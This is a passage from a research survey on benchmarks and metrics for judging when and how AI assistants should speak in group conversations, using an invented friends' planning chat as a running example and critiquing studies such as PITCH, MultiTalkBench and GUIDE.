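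Some models try to predict the next speaker instead of waiting for silence. In *Triadic Multi-party Voice Activity Projection for Turn-taking in Spoken Dialogue Systems*, Elmers, Inoue and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict from audio alone who would speak next in three-person Japanese conversations. Such a model could help an assistant find an opening. But Oh, Hiraki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Jarvis* that such models predict when a change of speaker is possible, while an assistant also needs to know whether it should speak at all.

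Peng, Nuchged and colleagues (2026), in *Full-Duplex Speech Models Take the Floor When Asked, Not When Needed*, tested speech models that can listen and talk at the same time, separating the reason to speak from the opportunity a pause provides. They wrote 40 monologues on everyday topics and varied one sentence in each, making it a neutral remark, a direct question, a false claim or an announcement that the speaker was about to do something dangerous. They shortened every gap between words to at most 0.12 seconds, which left the models almost no pauses to react to.

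One of the models, PersonaPlex, started speaking within four seconds after 10% of neutral remarks, 7% of false claims, 16% of hazards and 34% of direct questions. After a neutral remark and 1.5 seconds of silence, it spoke 83% of the time. Another model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, said almost nothing while the speaker was talking and spoke 98% of the time after the silence. Asking the models at the start to interrupt if the speaker said anything wrong made little difference. When Peng and colleagues gave PersonaPlex ten seconds to reply, it challenged the false claim in 15% of its replies and warned of the danger in 7%.

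The monologues have one speaker, so they do not test group conversation. A model that reacts mainly to silence would probably do worse in a group, where there are more pauses and most are chances for someone else to speak.

### A useful remark at the wrong moment

Suppose the friends' planning chat includes an assistant that knows the Lebanese place asks groups for a deposit. This information is relevant throughout the chat. If the assistant posts it right after Priya's "I did it last time", it separates her message from Mara's "So is that a yes?" and adds a third topic when the friends have already confused two. If it waits until Jonas has rung the restaurant, he will already know. A good moment would be just after he writes "I'll ring them now".

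A reader can't tell from the transcript which moment the friends would have preferred, because nobody in it mentions a deposit. For *When Should AI Chime In?*, Wang and colleagues therefore asked people who had taken part in the conversations. The resulting benchmark, PITCH (October 2026), contains 35 unscripted chats among 89 participants, with 2,194 messages in total.

Groups of two to four people typed to one another for 15 to 25 minutes, either planning a trip or event or discussing a research question. Afterwards they reread the chat and wrote 384 factual messages that an assistant could usefully have contributed, with optional help from a search tool and an AI drafting tool. Everyone in the group then judged each message independently, for a total of 1,091 judgments. They marked the ideal turn to insert the message after and an acceptable window around that turn, or said that it should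 not appear at all. After seeing one another's choices, participants could change their own, but they kept the same ideal turn in 85% of the judgments they revisited.

This method gives PITCH better evidence about timing than labels from outsiders would, but it has two weaknesses. Only 44 of the 1,091 judgments (4%) were that a message should not appear, which is unsurprising because group members had written the messages to be useful. PITCH therefore tests when to make a good remark and hardly tests whether to speak at all. Also, the median planning chat had two participants, so at least eight of the 14 planning chats were not group conversations.

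### Why the correct answer is a set of turns

Participants often disagreed about the best moment, and all chose the same ideal turn for only 30% of the messages. For half of the messages, the earliest and latest ideal turns were at most two turns apart, but for a tenth they were 19 or more apart. Participants agreed more about which turns were acceptable. A typical window of acceptable turns was six or seven turns wide, and for 296 of the 384 messages (77%), at least one turn fell within everyone's window.

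Wang and colleagues found that people tended to agree on where a message belonged when it had an obvious anchor, such as a question about a bus fare. They disagreed when the message could serve different purposes in different places. For example, one group's snack suggestion could go where food first came up or much later, when the topic returned.

Averaging the choices would be a mistake because it can pick a moment that nobody chose. Suppose Mara wants to hear about the deposit after message 1, before anyone commits to the restaurant. Priya wants to hear after message 2, when Jonas asks about collecting money, and Jonas wants to hear after message 6, when he is about to ring. The average is message 3, Priya's "I did it last time", which is the worst moment in the chat to mention the deposit.

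PITCH instead counts a placement as correct if it matches any participant's ideal turn. A more lenient score accepts any turn inside at least one person's window, and a stricter one requires it to be inside everyone's. As with emotion labels, accepting anyone's answer makes the test easier. The effect is small for ideal turns, since a random turn matches one only 3.7% of the time, but larger for windows, since a random turn falls inside one 25.5% of the time.

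Another score avoids the problem by measuring the share of the group that a placement satisfies. By this score, before participants saw one another's choices, one participant's ideal turn matched that of 31.3% of the others on average and fell inside the windows of 67.7%. Afterward, these figures were 40.6% and 76.1%.

### Live decisions and decisions in hindsight

Wang and colleagues tested 15 models, most of them both with and without reasoning, for a total of 28 configurations. They presented the task in three ways.

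- In turn-by-turn replay, the model sees the chat one turn at a time and decides at each turn whether to post the message. Its first "yes" is final.
- In replay with a five-turn lookahead, the model runs five turns behind the chat, so it knows what people said next before it commits.
- With the full transcript, the model reads the finished conversation and picks one turn.

The team first had a language model remove phrases such as "to answer your question" from the messages, because these phrases would have revealed where the messages belonged. Separately, lay people recruited online did the turn-by-turn task. The table gives the percentage of placements that met each standard. The last column covers only the 296 messages for which everyone's windows overlapped.

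| | Someone's ideal turn | Someone's window | Everyone's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random turn | 3.7 | 25.5 | 7.6 |
| Models, turn by turn | 19.0 | 50.5 | 24.2 |
| Models, five-turn lookahead | 22.4 | 52.2 | 27.8 |
| Lay people, turn by turn | 23.7 | 53.7 | 33.2 |
| Models, full transcript | 57.8 | 92.7 | 73.3 |

When the models had the full transcript, they were about as good as the participants. Their placements matched the ideal turns of 37.1% of the group on average and fell inside the windows of 76.8%. When the models had to decide live, these figures dropped to 11.8% and 34.5%.

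Nearly all the live errors came from posting too early. In 46.4% of cases the model posted the message before anyone's window had opened, and in 1.0% after every window had closed. On average, participants placed messages about halfway through a conversation, while the models placed them about a quarter of the way through.

The model sends messages too early partly because small errors accumulate. It has to output "no" at every turn before the right one, and one premature "yes" ends the attempt. If the earliest acceptable moment comes after turn 20 and the model wrongly outputs "yes" at 3% of the turns before that, it will be too early in 1 − 0.97²⁰ = 46% of attempts. A model could therefore be right at 97% of individual turns and still produce the observed rate of premature messages. Placements that came too early were on average 15.2 turns ahead of the nearest ideal turn, which is usually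 too far off for the lookahead to help much.

The test's design probably makes models more likely to speak too soon, because they have each finished message from the first turn, before the conversation reaches its topic. A real assistant would often look up hotel prices only after someone mentioned hotels, so it would have less chance to bring them up too early.

Wang and colleagues also examined the reasons the models gave for posting. Another language model classified 4,349 of these justifications. By its classification, the models argued only that the message was relevant to the current turn in 92.8% of cases, argued that the moment was right in 7.0%, and weighed the option of waiting in 0.14%. This fits the high rate of early messages, but the sample is one-sided because it excludes cases where a model considered waiting and chose to wait.

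Lay people also struggled with the live task: they matched an ideal turn 23.7% of the time and were too early 39.7% of the time. Most of the drop from 57.8% to 19.0% therefore seems to come from the task itself, since nobody knows how a conversation will continue. The participants who set the correct answers had read the whole chat, so even a very good live assistant would fall well short of 100%.

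It is less certain that lay people do better than the models. Their 23.7% is based on 331 placements according to the appendix, which gives a margin of error of nearly five points, but the main text mentions only 192. Their 4.7-point lead could be due to chance, and it is a lead over the average model configuration. The best configuration, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash with reasoning, matched an ideal turn 32.8% of the time, well above the lay people, and the worst did so 6.2% of the time.

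PITCH can't show whether a live message would have improved the conversation. If the assistant had mentioned the deposit early, the friends might have chosen another restaurant. Each message is also judged as if it were the assistant's only one, though a third interruption in ten minutes is more annoying than the first. The participants came largely from American universities, and their research chats were mostly about AI and computing, so other groups may have different preferences.

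### SocialOmni's questions: who, when and how

*SocialOmni* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests timing at a single moment of a video. The benchmark, first released in March 2026, uses clips of 10 to 30 seconds from sources such as talk shows, interviews, films and everyday conversations. Its 2,000 "who" questions ask which person is speaking at a marked moment and what they are saying. Its 200 "when" questions stop the clip, describe one of the people in it, and ask whether that person should begin a substantive turn now. If the model correctly answers yes, a "how" question asks it to write what the person should say.

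VITA-1.5, an open model, had the highest accuracy of the 11 models on the "when" questions, at 65.5%. Always answering yes would score 64.0%, because yes is the correct answer to 128 of the 200 questions. With so few questions, VITA-1.5's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 59% to 72%, so the test can't show whether it does better than always answering yes. The model answered yes 167 times, including on 54 of the 72 questions where the person should have stayed silent.

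Answering yes whenever the clip ends in at least one second of silence gave 63.5% accuracy. This rule had a higher macro F1 than VITA-1.5 (57.2 against 55.5). OmniVinci, another open model, had the best macro F1 (62.0) and an accuracy of 64.5%, so it distinguished the two cases better than the model with the highest accuracy.

Recognising the speaker and knowing when to speak were separate abilities. Qwen3-Omni answered 74.7% of the "who" questions correctly (guessing gives 25%), but only 58.0% of the "when" questions. VITA-1.5 answered 32.1% of the "who" questions correctly.

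Five of the models received no audio. The service Xie and colleagues used to run Google's four Gemini models sent them only still pictures, and GPT-4o received pictures and an automatic transcript. The Gemini models' scores on "when", between 49.5% and 55.5%, therefore reflect how well they judge from silent pictures whether somebody should speak, and don't indicate how they would do in a meeting with sound. The leading model, VITA-1.5, may not have made much use of sound either, since it scored 66.0% on video alone.

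SocialOmni's labels are about the person in the video. A correct answer shows that a model can follow human turn-taking to some extent, but it doesn't show when the people in the video would have welcomed an assistant. Because each question tests the model at one moment, the benchmark also can't detect the accumulation of small errors that hurts models in PITCH.

### Labels without asking the participants

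PITCH needed a 90-minute session with each group to produce about eleven messages per chat. That is too slow for training a model, which needs many thousands of examples, so researchers have looked for labels that are faster to collect.

One way to build a dataset on when an assistant should speak is to have a language model write both the conversation and the assistant's part in it. *When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) started with 16,000 questions from Yahoo Answers. For each question, GPT-4o-mini invented a group of people who might discuss it and chose the kind of contribution an assistant would make, such as correcting a fact. GPT-4 Turbo then wrote a discussion of at least 20 exchanges among two to six people. It was instructed to have the assistant speak one to three times and otherwise output a symbol for silence after each person's turn. The dataset has 216,799 examples.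 In each, a model sees up to eight messages and must choose whether to speak or stay silent.

These labels are correct only if GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, put the assistant's remarks in the right places. They also imply that nearly every discussion needs an assistant to speak, since only 2.8% of the conversations contain no remark from it. The assistant's contribution was settled before the model wrote the first line, and the model's instructions called for a clear trigger. Real conversations rarely lead up to an assistant's remark so clearly, and model-written talk differs from human talk in other ways too.

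Nama and colleagues report two error rates. The false interruption rate is the share of "silent" turns at which the model spoke, and the missed intervention rate is the share of "speak" turns at which it stayed silent. The survey *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026) recommends separating errors in this way, because neither frequent speech nor frequent silence is good in itself.

Without training on the dataset, Llama-3.3-70B interrupted at 75% of the turns when it should have stayed silent. Fine-tuning cut this to 5% and raised macro F1 from 32.5 to 74.7, but the model then missed 49% of the moments when it should have spoken. The team further trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, with rewards for correct decisions and an extra penalty for false interruptions. Half of the turns in this training were "speak" turns, which kept the model from learning to always stay silent. Its missed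 interventions fell from 52% to 19%, but its false interruptions rose from 4% to 23%.

Only about 14 in every 100 examples are "speak" turns, so the second version is less balanced than those rates suggest. Over 100 turns, the fine-tuned model would speak about ten times, and about four of those remarks would be unwanted. After the further training, it would speak about 31 times, and about 20 would be unwanted. It missed fewer opportunities to speak, but few groups would tolerate that many unwanted remarks.

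The other method that takes little work is to relabel existing transcripts. In *Speak or Stay Silent*, Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues (2026) used transcripts from AMI, *Friends* and company earnings calls. At the end of an utterance, they labeled each person who had not been speaking "speak" if that person produced the next utterance and "silent" otherwise. This gave 120,160 decision points, 83% of them from earnings calls. The earnings calls are real conversations, while those in AMI and *Friends* are mostly staged or scripted.

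The method needs no annotators, but it rests on the doubtful assumption that an agent should do what a person did. When Mara asks the table "Can you ring them?", Jonas, Priya or Tom could all reasonably answer. If Jonas does, Priya's and Tom's silence is labelled correct, and a model that speaks for either of them is marked wrong. People also stay quiet because they are shy or tired, and they talk because they want to tell a joke or win an argument. An assistant has no landlord story of its own to tell, so learning to speak whenever Jonas does would make it talk far too much.

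One of the published examples shows how arbitrary a label can be. In a *Friends* scene, Chandler says "Get there faster Joey!" and Joey gasps as he finally understands. Joey's label is "silent" because he gasps instead of talking, though a spoken reply would have been just as natural.

Three annotators tried to predict the labels for 360 decision points from *Friends*. Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on "speak" and "silent" cases, was only 60% to 66%, where guessing gives 50%. Their agreement with one another was an average kappa of 0.49. They did worst when the scene mentioned or involved a character who then said nothing, getting only 28% of those cases right.

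The best model without fine-tuning, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 60.5% and 64.5% on the three sources, and fine-tuned models reached about 72% on AMI and *Friends*. Bhagtani and colleagues conclude that their best fine-tuned models match or exceed people. But on *Friends*, this means they are better at guessing what the scriptwriters did next, and the labels can't show whether the models have better judgment about when to speak.

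The mix of labels is also unrealistic. In a four-person meeting, the same person carries on after 36.3% of utterances, so each of the three listeners speaks next about 21% of the time on average. Yet half of the AMI decision points have the label "speak", so the processing must have dropped many silent cases. A model that is right 72% of the time on both kinds of case would speak at about 37 of every 100 decision points in a real meeting, and at 22 of those 37, the person it was playing stayed silent.

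### Planting a reason to speak

Researchers can also control the reasons for speaking by writing a conversation around a request or an error and deciding in advance what the assistant should do. For *Duplex-MPE* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a language model wrote 2,000 scenes in which three or four people talk while an assistant called Aria is present, and a speech synthesiser voiced them. Each scene contains one open request for Aria, as well as turns that mention her or are meant for somebody else. The benchmark separately scores whether the assistant responds, whether its answer is right, whether it stays silent at other times, and whether it stops talking when a person answers first.

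Separate scores for responding and staying silent matter because a system that never stops talking can respond to every request. PersonaPlex was talking after 99% of the requests that named Aria, but it stayed silent in only 4% of the windows where it should have. MiniCPM-o 4.5 responded to 95% of requests and stayed silent in 93% of those windows, though only 45% of its answers were correct. A measure of how much a system speaks, such as the participation score that *MultiTalk* (2026) calculates from a ratio of speaking spans, can't show on its own whether the system is responding to requests or just talking constantly.

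Recognising a request is harder when nobody says the assistant's name. Ma and colleagues made two versions of each scene, one in which the request names the assistant, Aria, and one in which only the context shows that it is for her. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which read a transcript with the speakers' names, responded to 94.7% of the named requests and 30.4% of the others. For each of the eight speech systems, the response rate differed by at most 1.2 percentage points between the two versions. These systems may have worked out from context who was being addressed, or they may have ignored the name.

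Oh and colleagues generated a group discussion of each of 180 research papers and inserted 24 events per discussion, such as a wrong figure, a question nobody could answer, or a mistake that a speaker soon corrected. Their assistant, Jarvis, has access to the paper. When it detects a problem, it waits a few turns to see whether the group solves it, because people generally prefer to correct their own mistakes. Jarvis stayed silent in 97% of cases where the group had solved the problem. It responded to 91% of the unanswered questions and 77% of the errors.

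In this setting, unlike in PITCH, an agent that waits can follow a clear rule and speak if nobody has corrected the mistake. The rule works for facts that a document can settle. It would also suit Tom's case, where an assistant could give Mara a few turns to remember before telling him about the Italian restaurant. It doesn't help an agent decide whether to draw out somebody who seems hurt.

Oh and colleagues then had Jarvis join video meetings with 23 participants in total. 85% of its interventions came within two turns of the problem, and 163 of 164 contained correct or partly correct information. Participants preferred Jarvis to raise its hand and wait for an invitation, which let them choose when it spoke, rather than find an opening and speak directly.

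## Quality: judging what an agent says and how it responds to feelings

PITCH supplies the message and tests only where a model puts it. In real use, an assistant also has to decide what to say, which is harder to score because many messages would be acceptable. After Priya's "I did it last time" in the planning chat, an assistant could offer to collect the money, ask Priya whether she means the gift, or suggest that everyone pay a share directly. Jonas or Tom could sensibly write any of these too.

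The traditional method compares a model's message with the reference, which is the message a person really sent at that point. BLEU, a score borrowed from machine translation, counts the short runs of words that the two messages share. BERTScore compares the meanings of their words. With both scores, the reference counts as the right answer. In the planning chat, the reference after Priya's message is Mara's "So is that a yes?", which shows that she has misunderstood. A model that wrote the same words would get full marks even though the question adds to the confusion, and the three helpful messages would score poorly. The same problem can affect any test in which a model writes a person's next line, as in SocialOmni's "how" questions.

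*MPCEVAL* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a real group solving a logic puzzle. Four cards show 5, 6, N and A, and the players must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. After a player called Tiger suggests turning over all the numbers, Ox asks "hm why the odd numbers". A model writing Ox's reply instead explained, correctly, that they needed to turn over only the A and the 5, but its BLEU score was 0.006 out of 1.

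It is hard to say which message is better. The model's message solves the puzzle, which a team in a hurry would want. Ox's question makes Tiger explain his idea, and the group might learn more from that, so a teacher might prefer it.

### Measures that need no reference

That paper's benchmark, MPCEval, uses measures that a program can calculate without a reference. They cover who speaks, what the speaker says, and whether the message fits that speaker. For a single message, the program checks whether someone has just named the predicted speaker and how recently that person spoke. It also measures how much of the wording is new, where a value near 0 suggests repetition and a value near 1 suggests a change of subject. To judge whether a message fits its speaker, the program compares its meaning with that of the speaker's earlier messages.

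Other measures describe a whole conversation. Normalised speaker entropy (NSE) shows how evenly the speakers share the turns:

NSE = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ / log₂ S

Here pᵢ is speaker i's share of the turns and S is the number of speakers. If three people take 10, 5 and 5 turns, their shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The top of the fraction is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5, and log₂ 3 is 1.585, so the score is 0.95. That is close to 1, even though one person spoke twice as often as each of the others. With a split of 12, 7 and 1, the score would still be 0.75.

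The measure can also miss a person who never speaks. In the six-message version of the planning chat, Mara, Jonas and Priya write two messages each and Tom writes none. S is a perfect 1 if it counts only people who speak, and 0.79 if it includes Tom. To test whether an assistant draws quiet people in, a developer would have to fix the list of participants beforehand.

Because a one-word turn counts as much as a long one, Zhang and colleagues also measure how evenly the speakers contribute information. They remove each speaker's messages, one speaker at a time, and calculate how much the range of meanings in the conversation shrinks. If only one speaker's removal makes much difference, the information is concentrated in that person's messages.

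Zhang and colleagues applied these measures to conversations about the card puzzle. The table compares the human conversations with those that six language models generated.

| Measure | Meaning of a high score | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker entropy | speakers share the turns evenly | 0.962 | 0.960–0.987 |
| Information concentration | a few speakers supply most of the information | 0.245 | 0.366–0.445 |
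| Progression distance | the conversation ends far from where it began | 0.850 | 1.127–1.648 |
| Steadiness of progression | each message moves on by a similar amount | 0.873 | 0.807–1.021 |
| Speaker consistency | speakers keep to their own themes | 0.528 | 0.862–0.951 |

People shared the information most evenly but scored lowest on progression distance and speaker consistency. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat human conversation as a gold standard. Their conclusion is reasonable, since people do ramble and talk over one another, but the results are at least as much a reason to doubt the measures.

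Changing one's mind lowers the speaker consistency score, even though it is much of the point of discussing a puzzle. The people solving the puzzle had no assigned roles, and someone might propose a card, make a joke, agree with a friend and then change her mind. A generated character who repeats the same view in every message scores higher.

A measure of how predictable each message is to a language model has a similar bias. People's messages averaged 0.232 and the models' averaged 0.839. Language models naturally write text that is predictable to language models, so this gap is weak evidence about quality.

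The figures for progression are also hard to interpret. The paper defines progression distance as the difference in meaning between the first and last messages, divided by the number of turns. With the usual way of representing meanings, two messages can be at most 2 apart, so a conversation of 20 turns could score no more than 0.1. The published scores are around 1, so they probably leave out the division. If so, a conversation scores higher the further it ends from its starting point, and a group that begins by asking which cards to turn over and ends by choosing two of them would score low despite completing the task. The paper also reports that the models progressed more steadily than people, although people ranked fourth out of seven on its steadiness score.

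Zhang and colleagues have not yet checked their measures against human ratings, so nobody knows which measures track quality. For now they are useful for describing conversations, for example by showing that a model's characters never change the subject, but a person has to decide whether that matters. None of the measures covers emotion.

### Language models as judges

Researchers can also ask a large language model to score a conversation against written criteria. An LLM judge can accept replies that nobody anticipated and assess qualities that are hard to put in a formula, such as whether a speaker answered an objection. Its scores may be questionable, though. In the card-puzzle example, the judge G-Eval gave the model's solution 2.7 for engagement and Ox's question 1.0, even though asking a question is an obvious way to engage Tiger.

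*MultiTalk* uses an LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B, for its benchmark MultiTalkBench, released in September 2026. The benchmark has 104 samples from real recordings in English and Chinese, including meetings, dinner parties and conversations in cars. The samples average 32.6 minutes, far longer than the clips in most speech tests. The model being tested takes the place of one named person and receives a description of that person's background and personality. It also receives the other people's recorded speech and produces its own. A program inserts the model's words into the transcript, and the judge scores them.

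The judge gives marks from 1 to 5, which the program converts to a scale from 0 to 100. The criteria fall into three equally weighted groups:

- General quality covers clarity, relevance, fit with the agenda and contribution to progress.
- Multi-party skill covers remembering who said what, answering people with different positions differently, combining information from several speakers, handling disagreement, remembering that everyone can hear, and not being swayed by the latest or most repeated request.
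- Role performance depends on whether the person is acting as a facilitator, a driver of new proposals, a collaborator or an evaluator.

The table shows the average scores. Moshi-MTB is the model that the MultiTalk team trained, and Moshiko is the model they started from.

| System | General | Multi-party | Role | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real person | 80.53 | 64.18 | 61.51 | 68.74 |
| Moshi-MTB | 18.73 | 8.56 | 12.16 | 13.15 |
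| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 16.35 | 9.00 | 7.81 | 11.05 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 6.93 | 2.81 | 5.08 | 4.94 |
| Moshiko | 4.96 | 2.41 | 6.62 | 4.66 |
| PersonaPlex | 2.76 | 1.71 | 3.10 | 2.52 |

All five are open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, so the table doesn't show how well the best commercial voice systems perform. Moshi-MTB's lead over MiniCPM-o comes from the English recordings, as their scores on the Chinese ones are almost the same, at 16.27 and 16.23.

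The comparison with the real person is unfair to the models because the recorded people cannot react to them. Suppose a model takes Priya's place and offers to collect the money. In the recording, Jonas still says "Sorry, I'll do it", because he is answering what the real Priya said, so the model looks as if it has misread the conversation. One criterion is whether the discussion was clearer or closer to a decision after the speaker's contribution, but a model can't change a recorded discussion. This explains only part of the gap. Clarity depends much less on how others respond, yet the real people scored 69.7 for it and the best model scored 19.4.

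The scoring also counts "not applicable" as the lowest mark. If half of the conversations had no disagreement among three or more people, even a perfect participant would average only 50 for handling disagreement. The real people averaged 40.6, which may mean that their conversations often had no such disagreement.

MultiTalkBench reports participation separately, using a formula instead of the judge. The program takes the time from the person's first word to their last as a share of the whole conversation, r, and does the same for the model:

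participation = 100 × max(0, 1 − |r_model − r_person|)

Suppose the real person speaks first in minute 2 and last in minute 30 of a 32-minute meeting, so r is 28/32. A model that says "yes" at minute 2, "okay" at minute 30 and nothing in between has the same r and scores 100. The formula ignores everything between the first word and the last, although the paper presents the measure as showing whether a system spoke "at the right rate".

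A model that says nothing has an r of 0, so it would score 12.5 in this meeting. If the person it replaced had spoken only during one three-minute stretch, the silent model would score about 91. PersonaPlex had the highest participation of the five models, 97.87, and the lowest final score. MultiTalk sensibly leaves participation out of the final score.

To check the judge, people scored 20 samples from each of the five models. The rankings of these 100 samples by the judge's final scores and by the human scores had a correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the same order. A second judge, Qwen3.5-27B, reached 0.85. These are good results, but the models differed greatly in quality, so a judge could get a high correlation just by separating models that said something relevant from models that didn't. The check doesn't show that the judge can rank two competent speakers, which it will need to do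 as models improve.

### Groups with a live agent

Live groups solve the problem of the recording that can't react, and the people in the conversation can report how it felt. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (October 2026) tested AI facilitators with 894 people in text chats of three. Each group did three tasks, in an order that varied between groups, with up to ten minutes for each:

- They discussed a policy, such as police use of live facial recognition, with no need to agree.
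- They negotiated over real money. Players A and B could share $9 and leave out C, A and C could share $7, B and C could share $5, or all three could share $10.
- They chose a charity to receive $3, which required a unanimous decision.

In the first of two stages, 144 groups had a facilitator that followed instructions the researchers had written for each task. A program then used some of these conversations, along with the participants' ratings, to write a single set of rules for all three tasks. It started from an empty list, and an LLM judge compared each new version with the one before. The final list had 53 rules, such as staying silent during rapid exchanges and addressing one question to one person. In the second stage, 154 new groups had a facilitator that followed the learned rules. Both facilitators ran on gemini-3-flash.

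Before the second stage, the researchers compared the two facilitators at 736 points in conversations from 29 groups that the program had not learned from. The judge chose the learned facilitator's decision 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half. The researchers had adjusted the judge's criteria until it agreed reasonably well with human annotators (kappa of 0.70). But the same judge had guided the learning, so part of the lead may come from fitting this judge's choices.

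The live results were less clear. In the table, p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the two facilitators were equally good. The first four measures are ratings from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Instructions for each task | Learned rules | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological safety | 4.62 | 4.67 | 0.057 |
| Felt heard | 4.35 | 4.40 | 0.202 |
| Comfortable speaking | 4.63 | 4.69 | 0.049 |
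| Friction and anger | 1.60 | 1.42 | <0.001 |
| Groups that agreed on a charity (%) | 88.2 | 83.8 | 0.27 |
| Valid split of the money (%) | 84.6 | 76.8 | 0.11 |
| Facilitator's messages per chat | 5.31 | 4.00 | <0.001 |

The clearest benefit was the drop in friction, although people reported little friction with either facilitator. Psychological safety, which the researchers had chosen as their main measure, rose by only 0.05 points, and that could be chance. Members of the same group also gave more similar ratings for friction, which the researchers take as a sign of a fairer experience. Ratings near the bottom of a scale have less room to differ, though, so the lower average may explain some of this similarity.

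The paper's conclusion that the learned facilitator preserved the groups' results is weakly supported, because all three agreement measures in the two decision tasks fell. For the valid split of the money, the data are consistent with anything from a gain of about 2 points to a drop of about 17. One possible cause of the decline is that the learned rules left out a reminder that shares had to be whole dollars.

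The researchers did not assign groups to the two facilitators at random. They ran one study after the other, and people in the second expected less of AI facilitators before they started (3.93 against 4.10). No group worked without a facilitator, so the results can't show whether either version was better than none. The paper notes that in earlier live studies facilitation rarely improved agreement, though people liked having it.

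Participants disagreed with the LLM judge, rating the learned facilitator about 0.3 points lower for making the discussion productive. Lower expectations account for about 0.2 points of this, and the remaining 0.09 could be chance (p = 0.08), but the ratings show no sign of the clear win that the judge's scores had predicted. The researchers suggest that the judge scored each decision separately and rewarded restraint every time, while participants experienced the accumulated silence. The same could happen with any judge that scores one message at a time.

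Oh and colleagues also tested Jarvis, the speech agent that corrects factual errors, with live groups in 14 video meetings, each discussing a research paper. Nine meetings had three people and five had two, including the researcher who led them. The researcher deliberately made 84 false statements. Jarvis acted on 52 of them, participants corrected another 10 first, and 22 went uncorrected. In one meeting, Jarvis answered a question after the group had moved on to another topic.

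Participants most valued being able to check the agent's claims. When Jarvis began showing the relevant passage on screen, their average rating for trusting its answers rose from 2.48 to 4.74 out of 5. Everyone saw the version without the passage first, so some of the rise may come from getting used to the agent. The preference for a raised hand was weaker. Ten of the 23 participants chose it, five wanted Jarvis to speak directly, and eight said it depended. Participants most often said they wouldn't want Jarvis at formal or high-stakes events, followed by private conversations with family and friends.

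### Tests of empathy with one person to comfort

Most tests of how systems respond to feelings have two parties. In EmpatheticDialogues, one person describes an emotional situation and the other replies. SOTOPIA gives two characters private goals and has them act out a scene, such as a negotiation. Multi-Bench and EIBench also have two sides, so they don't test whether a system accounts for how a third person will take its reply.

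*MASCOT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a companion system in which three AI characters support a single user, might seem to be an exception. The characters are called Anchor, Catalyst and Beacon. Another model, the director, chooses which character speaks next and gives it instructions, such as to build on a small success the user has mentioned. This design should stop the characters from all giving the same bland sympathy.

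Only one of the several speakers in the conversation, the user, has feelings to consider, and in these experiments another language model played the user. The emotional support tests used situations from EmpatheticDialogues and ESConv, a set of conversations between a person seeking support and a supporter. The researchers also tested the system on QMSum, a collection of meetings, but there the characters had jobs such as taking minutes and recording decisions.

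An LLM judge gave MASCOT an overall score of 76.9 out of 100 on positive situations from EmpatheticDialogues and 70.5 on negative ones. The best competing system scored 67.6 and 63.0. The comparison is biased towards MASCOT because the researchers trained its characters with the same kind of criteria that the judge used to score them.

People also preferred MASCOT. In one study, 40 people compared pairs of responses without knowing which system had written them, and chose MASCOT's about 69% of the time against each of two competitors. In another, two people judged each of 100 conversations, and 151 of the 200 judgments (75.5%) favoured MASCOT.

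The second study gives reason for caution in judging comfort, because its two judges agreed no more often than chance (a kappa of 0). Both preferred MASCOT in 57 conversations, which means that exactly one did in 37 and neither did in 6. These are the numbers expected if each judge had ignored the conversation and chosen MASCOT at random 75.5% of the time. Both generally preferred MASCOT, perhaps for its style, but there is no sign in Wang and colleagues' results that they agreed on which situations it handled well.

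### Comforting one person in front of another

Suppose that after Priya's "Great", her answer when Jonas admits that he never collected the money, she adds, "So I've paid for it myself, again." Two of the others never paid her back last time. The assistant has no private channel, so everyone will hear what it says. It could respond in several ways:

- "That sounds really frustrating, Priya. You've been let down again."
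- "I'm sure Jonas didn't mean it."
- "Priya has paid for everyone. Shall I work out what each of you owes her?"
- Nothing, at least until Jonas has had a chance to apologise.

If Priya were alone with the assistant, the first reply would be a good one. It names her feeling and takes her side, and a judge on a two-party test would probably mark it highly. At the table, it also publicly accuses Jonas, who may defend himself and argue with her instead of apologizing. It also accuses the two people who still owe her money, whether or not the assistant knows about them.

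The second reply spares Jonas by telling Priya that she has less reason to be upset. The third treats the money as everyone's problem and gives Jonas an easy way to put things right, but it may sound cold to Priya if she wanted her annoyance acknowledged. Silence could be best, because an apology from Jonas would mean more to her than sympathy from a machine. Jarvis's rule of waiting to see whether people fix a mistake themselves would suit this case. But if Jonas changes the subject, the assistant's silence will have helped him ignore her.

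No single score can determine which reply is best. Suppose everyone then rates, from 1 to 5, how well the assistant handled the moment. The first reply gets 5 from Priya, 1 from Jonas, and 3 each from Mara and Tom. The third gets 3 from all four, so both replies average 3. Someone who thinks the assistant's first duty is to the person who was wronged will choose the first reply, and someone who wants the group to stay friends will choose the third.

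Of these tests, MultiTalkBench's group awareness criterion comes closest to this situation. It requires a speaker to remember that everyone can hear and to avoid strongly endorsing one person's controversial proposal in front of the others. Real people averaged 70.4 on it, and the best model averaged 15.8. But the criterion is more about proposals than hurt feelings, and because the people are recorded, they can't show whether a remark embarrassed them. GUIDE asked live participants about friction and whether they felt heard, but they were strangers using pseudonyms, with no shared history.

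*Multi-Party Empathetic Dialogue Generation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposed empathy in group conversation as a new task for dialogue systems. The scoring in any test of this would have to consider the person to blame as well as the person who is upset, whatever data the test used. Otherwise the first reply would score best at the friends' table, just as it does in private.

PITCH suggests a practical way to collect the missing judgments. Groups could reread a tense moment in their own chat, as its participants did, and each person could first rate several possible replies privately, which would keep their ratings separate in the data. Finding groups willing to share a real quarrel would be hard, but people acting out an invented one would have no real grievance to forgive.

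## From test scores to social competence: the steps of the inference

Suppose a company has an assistant that does well on the tests described so far, and wants to offer it to groups like Mara's as socially competent. Sapkota and colleagues come close to making this inference themselves. A figure caption in their survey lists identifying people's states of mind, understanding the dialogue and taking the right action, and then concludes, "Combining these capabilities makes for a social and intelligent agent." To get from high scores to that conclusion, the company needs at least five premises:

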